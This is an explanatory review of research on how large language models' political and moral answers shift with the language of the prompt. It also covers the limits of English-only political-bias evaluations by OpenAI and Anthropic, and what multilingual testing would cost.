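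This is a vivid example but weak evidence of a general pattern, because Smirnov held only one conversation in each language. He acknowledges that a second Russian conversation might have produced a milder answer. He hoped that making three requests per conversation would partly make up for this, but the later answers built on the earlier ones, so a harsh phrase early on could have influenced the rest. Each conversation also contained its own translation by the time ChatGPT analysed the document, so the text it was working from was not quite the same in both.

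Other tests have found the Russian government's wording in Russian-language answers. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that 29% of DeepSeek's Russian-language answers used Kremlin terms, such as "coup" for Ukraine's 2014 revolution and "special military operation" for the invasion. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* likewise describes Chinese AI as moving towards Kremlin narratives when asked in Russian, and criticises Western models for false balance.

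According to Riddle, an online publication about Russia, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the prompt language made only a marginal difference when it tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini for pro-Kremlin content. Pro-Kremlin narratives or links to related sources appeared in 18% of answers. The topic mattered much more than the language, and questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. The institute's measure combines what an answer argues with the sources it links to, so it could stay the same even if the vocabulary changed in the way Smirnov describes.

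Adapting a model for one country doesn't guarantee that it will resist the other side's claims in both languages. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. They tested the models on ten disputed wartime narratives, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". When prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the mix of training text, its languages and the format of the prompts. Another possible explanation is that training in Ukrainian mainly changed the model's answers in Ukrainian.

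### When a shift becomes a reversal

A shift of a given size reverses a model's stance only if the model starts close enough to neutral. Chupilkin's scores for Russian and Ukrainian each lie about 12.8 points from their midpoint of −57.7, so both favour the same side in the war in Ukraine. An equally large gap on another dispute would put the two answers on opposite sides only if their midpoint were within about 12.8 points of zero, as it would be if the model had no clear preference.

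This would explain why Alali and colleagues found no reversals on the 2022 war but several on less prominent disputes. Kashmir fits well, since models already gave inconsistent answers about it in English. The Aegean islands fit less well, because most models consistently favored Greece in English, yet GPT-4o-mini's answers still switched sides between Greek and Turkish. Perhaps its preference was consistent but not strong, which can't be seen from a count of stances. Or language may have had a larger effect on that dispute, because Greek and Turkish texts disagree more sharply than texts in most pairs of languages do.

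The lean on China reversed between languages in three of four models, probably because a moderate starting lean combined with a large shift. The models that Lim and Röttger tested wrote mostly neutral texts, so their average was fairly close to the middle, and censorship makes Chinese and English writing about the Chinese government unusually different.

The evidence for reversals comes mainly from older models. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 are all much older than the models Chupilkin tested in September 2026. Alali and colleagues found that changing the language altered GPT-4o's stance on six issues and GPT-5's on three. Newer models might therefore be steadier, although the counts are small. The newer models Chupilkin tested did not change sides on average, but he asked only about the war in Ukraine, on which most of the older models had also held their position.

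## How much answers on economic and social policy shift

A model's answers about taxes should change less with the language of the question than its answers about a disputed border. Greek and Turkish writers mostly take opposite sides over the Aegean islands, but French writers disagree with one another about taxes, as do German writers. Answers about abortion and religion might change more than those about taxes but less than those about borders, since majority opinion on both topics varies a lot from country to country.

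### Small differences between Western European languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested whether models agreed or disagreed with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements cover subjects such as welfare, migration, policing and the environment. They come from European voting advice applications, which are websites that ask voters about policies and match them with parties.

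The researchers controlled for chance and wording more thoroughly than most. Each of the 239 statements had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. They combined each version with 12 versions of the instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 516,240 answers per model in each language. They then dropped nine of their 15 models for answering too inconsistently. The remaining six included Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5.

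For each policy issue, they calculated

stance = (answers in favour − answers against) / all answers

which runs from −1 to 1. They also combined the issues into an overall left-right position. On that overall position, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. The clearest exception was the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian supported more protection than answers in English did. Three of the six models also had significant differences between languages on the environment or the welfare state. Differences between models were more common than differences between languages.

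A model that gives matching answers in five languages could have one set of opinions or five separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues trained two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, one to prefer left-wing answers and the other to prefer right-wing ones. They trained on English text only, using statements from party manifestos and direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and makes the preferred one more likely. If the opinions were separate for each language, only the English answers should have changed, but answers in all five languages shifted by similar amounts. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state in the right-trained Llama.

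*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports a similar result from a method that doesn't retrain the model. Its researchers recorded Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity while it processed liberal and conservative texts in English. For each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, they calculated a direction

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₁ is the average activity for one ideology and μ₀ the average for the other. Adding a multiple of v while the model was answering pushed its answers towards the chosen ideology. The English directions also worked on answers in French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. But the push had side effects outside English. At one setting, the average count of unusable answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8.

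Across the five languages that Weeber and colleagues studied, a developer who tested only in English would have placed the six models in roughly the right position on the left-right scale for users of the other four languages. Training in English to correct a political lean would also have corrected much of it in those languages.

Even there, an English test would have missed the stronger support for environmental protection. It would also have understated how much the training reduced the share of usable answers. That share was 99% for the original models and 96% for the trained ones in English, but 98% and 87% in French. The two groups contain different models, so the comparison is approximate. One possible reason for the larger drop in French is that models trained on English text sometimes replied in English.

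### Reasons for caution about other models and languages

The five languages all have plenty of training text and are used under broadly similar political systems. Weeber and colleagues warn that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic. In languages with less training text, they expect models to behave much as they do in English, because the models would have learned less from those languages.

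Mistral Large doesn't fit that expectation, because it answered yes to Swiss referendum proposals far more often in Romansh than in German. The same experiment by Barmettler also shows that a model's answers can change a lot between major languages. Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to 54% of the proposals in French, 65% in German and 94% in Italian. All its statistically significant differences between languages involved Italian.

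Weeber and colleagues dropped models that changed their answers when a statement was reworded. Such models may well also change their answers when the language changes, so the study may have excluded models like this one. Its results therefore apply to models with fairly steady opinions, and a developer would have to check that a model is steady before relying on these results.

A test can also miss differences between languages if it leaves out neutral answers. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that older models took sides on political questions in German but were more cautious and neutral in English. Llama 2 7B, for instance, took varied positions in German and stayed neutral in English. Weeber and colleagues' stance score can't show this difference because it counts only answers that clearly agree or disagree. An English-only test of Llama 2 7B would have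 missed the positions it took in German.

### Larger shifts on the Political Compass

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, gave the Political Compass test to 15 models in the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They also ran it in English while assigning the model a nationality, with openings such as "As a French citizen", and ran it a third way with both a nationality and a matching language. For each model, they found the average position on the compass and measured how far each result was from it:

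distance = √((economic − average economic)² + (social − average social)²)

| What the researchers varied | Average distance | Average economic score | Average social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, in English | 1.24 | −3.14 | −3.21 |
| Language | 3.15 | −1.24 | −1.93 |
| Both | 3.00 | −2.01 | −2.40 |

A distance of 3.15 is equivalent to a shift of about 2.2 points on each axis, on scales that run from −10 to 10. Language also mattered more than nationality in direct comparisons. Helwe and colleagues found differences significant at the 1% level in 19 of 30 comparisons (15 models on two axes) when they switched from English to a national language and kept the nationality the same, and in 11 when they added a nationality and kept the language the same.

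A model that understood nothing would also give scattered results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that random answers would produce a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. A model answering at random would therefore typically be √(3.91 + 1.54), or about 2.3 points, from its average position. The average distance of 3.15 is larger, so random answering alone doesn't explain it. Mistral 7B's average distance was only 2.19, below the random figure, and it completed the test in just 14 of the 33 languages.

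Poor comprehension could still account for part of the shift. Random answers average out to the centre of the compass, and the models' average positions were closer to the centre across languages than across nationalities. A model would produce that pattern if it gave clear left-wing answers in English and muddled ones in several other languages, but also if its opinions really differed between languages and partly cancelled out.

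*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* has better controls. It used the test's official translations in 14 languages and 11 wordings of the instructions, so it could compare differences between languages with those caused by wording. All seven open models gave significantly different results across languages on both axes. English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while answers in Turkish and Slovenian tended to be closer to the centre or to the right. Aya Expanse 8B came out right-wing and authoritarian in Turkish. An English test would therefore overstate how left-wing some of these models are for Turkish speakers.

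Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Bias Beyond Borders* that political answers differ systematically across more than 30 languages, but their scoring makes the size of the effect hard to judge. They use a separate program to label each answer, then multiply its confidence in the label by 10 for a strong opinion or 5 for a moderate one. An answer labelled "strongly agree" with 50% confidence scores 5, the same as one labelled "agree" with 100% confidence. If the program were less confident in Punjabi, Punjabi scores would move towards zero without any change in the opinions expressed.

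Nadeem and colleagues plot an average score for each language with a 95% confidence interval. Where an interval includes zero, the data don't establish which way the model leans in that language. A difference between two languages needs its own test, because two scores can be close together even when only one is clearly above zero.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied the prompt's language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other features. It sampled 300 combinations for each version of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Language significantly affected the scores, but so did the wording of the instructions and the answer format. The researchers interpret the language effect as a shift in a model's political position rather than a distinct way of reasoning for each culture. For example, a model could score somewhat further left in French than in Turkish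 but weigh the issues in much the same way.

### Abortion, religion and sexuality

Newer models can give noticeably different ratings to moral and religious subjects in different languages. In an informal test, two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. The test covered four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and averaged 20 answers for each combination of model, topic and language.

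Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised them for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, so the results don't simply split between liberal answers in English and more conservative ones in other languages. Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

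The average spread between languages, measured as a standard deviation, was 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. Each average comes from 20 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences, but translation is harder to rule out. The question also combines importance with approval. A model might rate religion higher in Arabic because religion is more important in many Arabic-speaking societies, without approving of it more.

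A difference in ratings may not change the advice people get. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model 15 questions about values. Some were survey questions and others were requests for advice, such as what a parent who disapproves of homosexuality should say to a gay son. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked each one three times per language to see how much answers varied by chance.

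The answers were mostly very similar. In every language, ChatGPT urged the parent to be open and supportive, and all three chatbots told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault. On abortion and the existence of God, they usually declined to give a direct opinion, whatever the language. Piper noticed that Claude, when used in a chat window, reasoned in English and then translated its answer, which might explain some of the similarity.

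Open-ended questions produced more variation. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put tolerance first in English and good manners first in Chinese. Chinese culture doesn't easily explain this difference, because DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about attending a protest against labour laws, DeepSeek reliably tried to talk the user out of going, which it didn't do in English. Piper judged the answers by reading them, with only three repeats, so the experiment could have missed small but consistent shifts like those in the 0-to-100 scores.

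### Comparing the answers with national surveys

A model's answers could vary with language because they reflect the opinions of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini and questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The surveys ask whether actions such as abortion, divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers used the surveys' own versions of the questions in each language and averaged ten answers to each version.

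They measured the difference between two languages, A and B, as

d(A, B) = √((1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average answers to question i and n is the number of questions. The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the languages with similar answers didn't match known language families. For each country, the researchers then combined the answers in its survey languages and compared them with what people there had said. The match was closest for English-speaking and Western European countries.

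The model also made countries look more alike than they are. Vicario and colleagues divided them into Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world. The gap between the two groups was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, although gaps within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The pattern depended on the subject:

- On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model condemned the behaviour almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people do.
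- On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around those typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers do.

The direction of some differences is unclear. In the paper, a negative difference means the model is stricter than local people on abortion and divorce, but more accepting on the death penalty and prostitution. The same sign can't mean both unless the calculation changed. This doesn't affect the finding that the model's variation doesn't match the variation between populations.

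Barmettler found something similar in Switzerland. On the proposals where French-speaking and German-speaking cantons voted most differently, models' French and German answers didn't show a correspondingly large gap. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.23 and not statistically significant, though 48 votes would often be too few to detect a modest relationship.

People disagree about whether a chatbot should match local opinion. Vicario and colleagues see a risk that chatbots will make moral views more uniform around the world. Piper welcomes consistency on subjects such as a daughter's right to higher education, because a model that adapted to sexist opinions would give a worse answer. Current models don't fully satisfy either preference, since their answers can vary by language without better representing the people who speak it.

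### Why the studies disagree

The choice of languages explains some of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues compared five closely connected languages, while the broader studies included Turkish, Persian and Thai. For those languages, both the training text and the model's proficiency may differ more from English. But Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found language-specific answers even among eight European languages. They gave more than 30 models human-translated survey questions and varied the order and labelling of the options. Models that answered consistently still gave different answers in different languages, but only on certain questions. This is compatible with a small average effect, because a few large differences can have little effect on an average of 239 statements.

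The size of the shift also depends on the questionnaire. Six models, including GPT-3.5, showed no overall left-right difference between English and Spanish on the voting advice statements. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that on the official versions of the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 scored about two points further to the economic right in Spanish. A few changed answers can move the economic score on that test a long way. The voting advice result rests on many more questions, and the researchers who used those statements averaged out much of the effect of wording.

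Translation quality also differed between the studies. Helwe and colleagues used Google Translate, and every model they tested in Thai answered "strongly disagree" to every statement. A translation error is a more likely cause than the models sharing a political outlook only in Thai. Nadeem and colleagues cite Helwe and colleagues for their statements but describe the statements as human-translated, which conflicts with Helwe and colleagues' account. Weeber and colleagues had better material, but models still answered translated statements differently from statements in their original language.

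Findings on model size look contradictory partly because researchers measure different things. Helwe and colleagues report that the smallest models in a family generally gave more consistent answers across languages than the largest. A small model might seem consistent only because its answers depend little on a statement's content and stay near the centre in every language.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* counts how many of the 91 possible pairs of languages differed significantly. On the social axis, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse had 28 such pairs and the 32-billion-parameter version had 53. But the larger version's results formed a tight cluster in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, while the smaller version's were spread over several quarters. When a model answers more consistently within each language, smaller differences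 between languages become statistically significant, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean larger shifts.

Among newer models, the more capable ones seem to be more consistent across languages on concrete decisions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answers in all four Swiss languages on more than 90% of referendums, although both shifted their ratings of moral topics in Arabic. A yes-or-no vote can miss shifts that would show up in a score out of 100.

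## What English-built evaluations can and cannot detect

A developer who tested in only one of Switzerland's national languages could have learned almost everything about how GPT-5.4 votes in Swiss referendums, but very little about how Mistral Large does. The developer wouldn't know in advance which kind of model it had. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their tests for political bias, which are in English and built around American politics.

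### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The questions on a topic range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. One charged question on immigration includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and another includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural subjects such as gender roles and parenting.

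An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the slant of the question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The evaluation scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity score above zero.

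OpenAI acknowledges that bias can vary across languages and cultures, and says it began with US English before testing elsewhere. It adds that in early results the main axes of bias were consistent across regions, "suggesting our evaluation framework generalizes globally". This claim is about the kinds of bias, not the amount. If ChatGPT's faults in Brazil and Japan are also mostly volunteered opinions and lopsided coverage, the same five axes will be useful there, but the scores could still be very different.

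A test across regions could be entirely in English, for example by comparing answers given to users in India and the United States. OpenAI gives no languages, sample sizes or scores for the early results. OpenAI's sentence is a reason to try the framework elsewhere, but it doesn't support assuming that ChatGPT is as balanced in Ukrainian as in English.

OpenAI derived the five axes from answers to this set of American prompts, so they may also be less universal than they look. An answer about Crimea could describe both governments' positions at equal length, offer no opinion and still take a side with the phrase "rejoined Russia". None of the axes deals specifically with loaded vocabulary, although a strict grader might count such wording as lopsided coverage.

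OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. The sample may well include languages other than English, but OpenAI doesn't say. The figure is also a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. As a hypothetical example, suppose one answer in 200 is political and 1% of traffic is in Ukrainian. Even if every political answer in Ukrainian were biased, those answers would make up only 0.005% of all answers.

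### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests from opposing perspectives, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covers nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades both answers in each pair, mainly for even-handedness, meaning whether the tested model helps both sides with similar depth and quality. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low mark. The grader also records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

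Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits of the test. It focuses mainly on current US politics and doesn't assess how models handle politics in other countries. It counts every topic equally, regardless of how much the public cares about it. It covers only single answers to short prompts, so it can't show what happens over a long conversation. Results can vary between runs, and a different definition of bias might produce quite different results.

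American companies had a commercial reason to start with American politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). His AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't be the whole reason for the test.

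Both companies also publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they run before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, covers harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. Its test of political even-handedness uses the same 1,350 pairs as before, and the card doesn't mention any language for that test. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic already tests other requests in seven languages, it has much of what it needs to test political answers in them too. But its main tables on harmful requests combine all seven languages into one rate, and a political test reported that way would hide a low score in one language.

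The model safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, covers difficult requests, users under 18, agents and images. The chapter contains no test of political answers in any language.

### What an English score estimates

Suppose a developer wants to know the average score of the answers its users receive. Let w be the share of use in each language and s the score in that language. The shares add up to 1, and the average is

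U = Σ wₗ sₗ

where the sum runs over all languages l. An English-only evaluation gives s_E, the English score, as its estimate of U. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

U − s_E = Σ wₗ (sₗ − s_E)

English adds nothing to this sum because English is being compared with itself. The error is small if few people use other languages, if scores in those languages are close to the English score, or if the differences cancel out.

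The table shows the last case. All its numbers are invented. The scores run from −100 to 100, as in Chupilkin's study of the war in Ukraine, and negative scores favour Ukraine.

| Language | Share of use | Score | Difference from English | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Russian | 0.2 | −30 | +20 | +4 |
| Ukrainian | 0.2 | −70 | −20 | −4 |

The error is zero, so the English test gets the average exactly right. Yet 40% of use is in a language whose answers are 20 points away from the English ones, and the Russian and Ukrainian answers are 40 points apart. A developer who reported only the average would miss this even after testing all three languages. The standard deviation does show it:

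√(0.6 × 0² + 0.2 × 20² + 0.2 × 20²) = √160 ≈ 12.6

If the Russian share rose to 0.3 and the Ukrainian share fell to 0.1, the error would become +4 and the standard deviation would be 12.0. The average depends on who uses the chatbot. The standard deviation changes less in this example, and each language's own score doesn't depend on the shares.

An average across all use can also hide a large shift in a language that makes up a small share of that use. In Lim and Röttger's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's net lean on issues about China was 35.6 points more supportive in Chinese than in English. If 5% of a chatbot's use were in Chinese and the rest in English, the English score would differ from the average across all use by only 1.8 points.

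The formula also needs a score that records the direction of bias, which the main scores in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests don't do. If ChatGPT favoured Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian, and got an OpenAI bias score of 0.1 in each, the difference between the scores would be zero. OpenAI could run its evaluation in every language and find no language effect, even though the answers favoured different sides. A multilingual version would have to record which side each answer favours as well as how biased it is.

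Researchers still dispute how large the differences are in practice. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics, using about 74,000 generated passages. Some passages argued for a position, some against it, and some were neutral. For each combination of conditions, Wang trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against by their embeddings, then measured where the neutral ones fell between them. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as choice of model.

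If that is right, comparing models in English leaves out the larger source of variation. It would also help explain how rankings can reverse between languages, as Mistral Large's did on the Political Compass. But Weeber and colleagues found more differences between models than between languages, and Lim and Röttger found that language and country of origin mattered about equally. Wang's method also sets a new scale for each combination, so the neutral point could move if the passages arguing for a position were unusually forceful in one language, even if the neutral passages stayed the same.

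### Four gaps, and what translation leaves open

Prompt language is only one of the ways in which an English-built evaluation can fall short.

| Gap | Something a developer could miss | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only in English | A model favours Russia only when asked in Russian | Matched prompts in several languages |
| Topics only American | A model is one-sided about Crimea in every language | Topics chosen by people who know the local disputes |
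| Graders checked only in English | A grader passes one-sided answers in Ukrainian | Native speakers marking a sample of answers |
| Retrieval left out | A Russian search brings state media into the answer | Tests of the finished product with web search on |

Translating the suite closes only the first gap. A Ukrainian version of OpenAI's evaluation would still contain questions about America's border with Mexico. It could usefully detect a change in how the model discusses American immigration, but it would not detect a slant on Crimea.

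An English test can miss a slant that appears in English if its questions are all about American topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro describes China's political system very favourably in both English and Chinese, so an English prompt about China would be enough to detect the slant. A suite based on US party platforms may not contain such a prompt.

Swedish researchers have built a test around local topics. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a team gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues before Sweden's 2026 election. The issues included whether the state should take over schools and whether to cut taxes. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, task and issue. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared the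 results with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

Grok 4 had been one of the two most even-handed models on Anthropic's American test, with a score of 96%. Both results could be correct, because Anthropic measured whether a model gives equal help to people who ask for opposite arguments, while the Swedish team measured which way the model's texts lean. Grok may also have changed between the two tests. But a Swedish user who relied on the 96% score would not have expected what the Swedish team found.

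The graders also need to be checked, because two graders can agree because they share a mistake. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Those figures are reassuring for American topics in English, but they measure only consistency. If two graders were both too generous to Ukrainian answers, as some graders are to languages with less text online, they would still agree often.

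An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders on a sample of 250 prompts. They disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one said only that the issue is complex and people disagree. Claude marked such pairs down because one side had received less substance. The choice of grader could therefore matter more in languages where a model writes shorter or vaguer answers, such as Arabic, in which Claude tends to be brief.

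*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes compared an LLM grader with human annotators on safety tests in ten languages. The grader and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including English. Most often, they disagreed because the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A grader could make a similar mistake with a political answer that opens with a promise of balance but then argues for one side.

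OpenAI left out web search because retrieval and source selection are separate systems. This helps isolate faults in the model and keeps the test repeatable, since search results change from day to day. But the test then misses any effect of the state media that a search in Russian can return. A developer could test with and without search, and save the retrieved pages to tell later whether the model or the search caused a change.

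### What English tests do catch

An English test can detect a slant that is present in every language. If a model gives good arguments for one party and weak ones for the other, an English test on that subject can reveal this at a fraction of the cost of a multilingual one. Llama 4's score of 66% indicated a problem that its developer could have worked on without translating anything. The fix might also carry over to other languages, as the effects of English-only training did in Weeber and colleagues' experiment.

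English tests are also good at comparing versions of a model. Anthropic didn't need a second language to trace Mythos 5.1's improvement to fairer treatment of requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. OpenAI didn't need one either to find that strongly charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

Many models appear to share some one-sidedness. In Wang's study, graders judged 14.5% of the paired passages for and against a position to be asymmetric. These cases were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and leaned the same way in all 11 models. OpenAI's prompts already cover immigration and gender roles, so its evaluation could detect that kind of bias when it occurs in English.

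Models do not always behave best in English. In the institutes' exercise, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower. English tended to score slightly higher overall, but a developer who treated the English result as the best case would have been wrong about privacy.

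### Equal answers can still be unfair

Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot favours Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Without telling users, the developer could have every question translated into English, answered in English and translated back. All users would then get the same account, apart from translation errors. Every difference in the error formula would be close to zero, and an English-only evaluation would be accurate for everyone.

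But if the English answers favoured Greece, the Turkish ones now would too. The developer would have removed the difference between languages but not the slant. English-only retrieval had a similar effect in the BordIRlines experiments, and reasoning in English could too, without any decision by the developer.

Checking for fairness therefore requires a standard other than the model's own answers in another language. Anthropic already uses one called the "Ideological Turing Test", in which Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. For the Aegean, Turkish readers would judge whether the Greek-language answer states Turkey's case properly, and Greek readers would judge how the Turkish-language answer states Greece's. A pair of answers could pass or fail this test whether they were identical or quite different.

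Different answers to the same question can also be correct. In the institutes' exercise, Canada's team assessed Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016. The right answer depended on where the user lived, which the language of the prompt didn't reveal.

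### Should answers be the same in every language?

The case for giving the same answer in every language is strongest for questions of fact, such as how the General Assembly voted on Crimea. Piper would extend it to some moral questions.

Another argument for giving the same answer in every language is accountability, which matters even for questions with no correct answer. Journalists can compare the speeches of a politician who makes opposite promises to two audiences, and anyone can buy newspapers from Athens and Istanbul and compare them. Chatbot conversations are private, so a Greek speaker doesn't see what the chatbot tells Turkish speakers and has no reason to suspect that it is different. If the developer tests only in English, it doesn't know either. Each group may conclude that a neutral machine has confirmed its side of a dispute, which could make the dispute harder to settle.

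People who object to uniform answers don't have to defend this. They worry about whose answer would become universal, and Vicario and colleagues' results suggest that on some moral questions it would be a Western one. Users also need answers about their own country's parties, even when two countries share a language. Manners vary too, and the annotators in the joint exercise noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite.

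These positions conflict less once it is clear which part of an answer each concerns. OpenAI's rule for slanted questions allows a model to mirror the user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to remain neutral. The same rule would work for language. An answer in Japanese could be more indirect than one in English and use local examples, but it should report the same facts, include the same main arguments and correct false premises just as readily. Which local laws and parties it discusses would depend on what the user says about their location, not on the language alone.

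Some cases would still be hard, because deciding which arguments are the main ones is a political judgement, and Greek and Turkish experts might produce different lists. If developers published scores and sample answers for each language, outsiders could see the differences and argue about whether they are justified. This could partly substitute for uniformity across languages. Most users would never read such a report, but journalists and researchers in each country could.

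### What better tests would cost

The cheapest improvement is to run an existing suite in a sample of languages. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs require 2,700 answers, so running them five times in each of seven languages would take 94,500 answers. A company with its own models can generate and grade those automatically. The repeated runs would show how much answers vary within a single language. Most of the money would go to people who check the translations and grade enough answers to find out whether the automatic grader is reliable.

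Choosing languages by number of users would keep the error in the average small, but it would probably leave out Ukrainian and Greek. A developer interested in the spread should add the languages spoken on each side of the disputes it tests. In Wang's study, the average pattern of ten models across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the pattern of the eleventh, so it makes sense to use published results for other models and first test the combinations that cause trouble for most of them.

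Local experts cost more than a translated test suite, but they find things it can't. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) recruited local experts in 15 countries to assess the free versions of eight chatbots during 2025. The study covered 30 combinations of country and topic, including elections in Egypt, caste in India and the health service in Romania. One group wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A second group, who had not written the texts, used them for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

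The answers generally sounded neutral, with country averages for neutrality of about 3.75 to 4.69, but balance fell to 3.50 in France and India and 3.38 in Peru. The experts' comments explain much of the gap. On French secularism, chatbots often described the principle but left out the laws people argue about, such as the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. On Romanian hospitals, they covered low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of hospital fires and the corruption cases that had damaged public trust. A grader following American instructions would have no particular reason to check whether an answer mentioned the fires.

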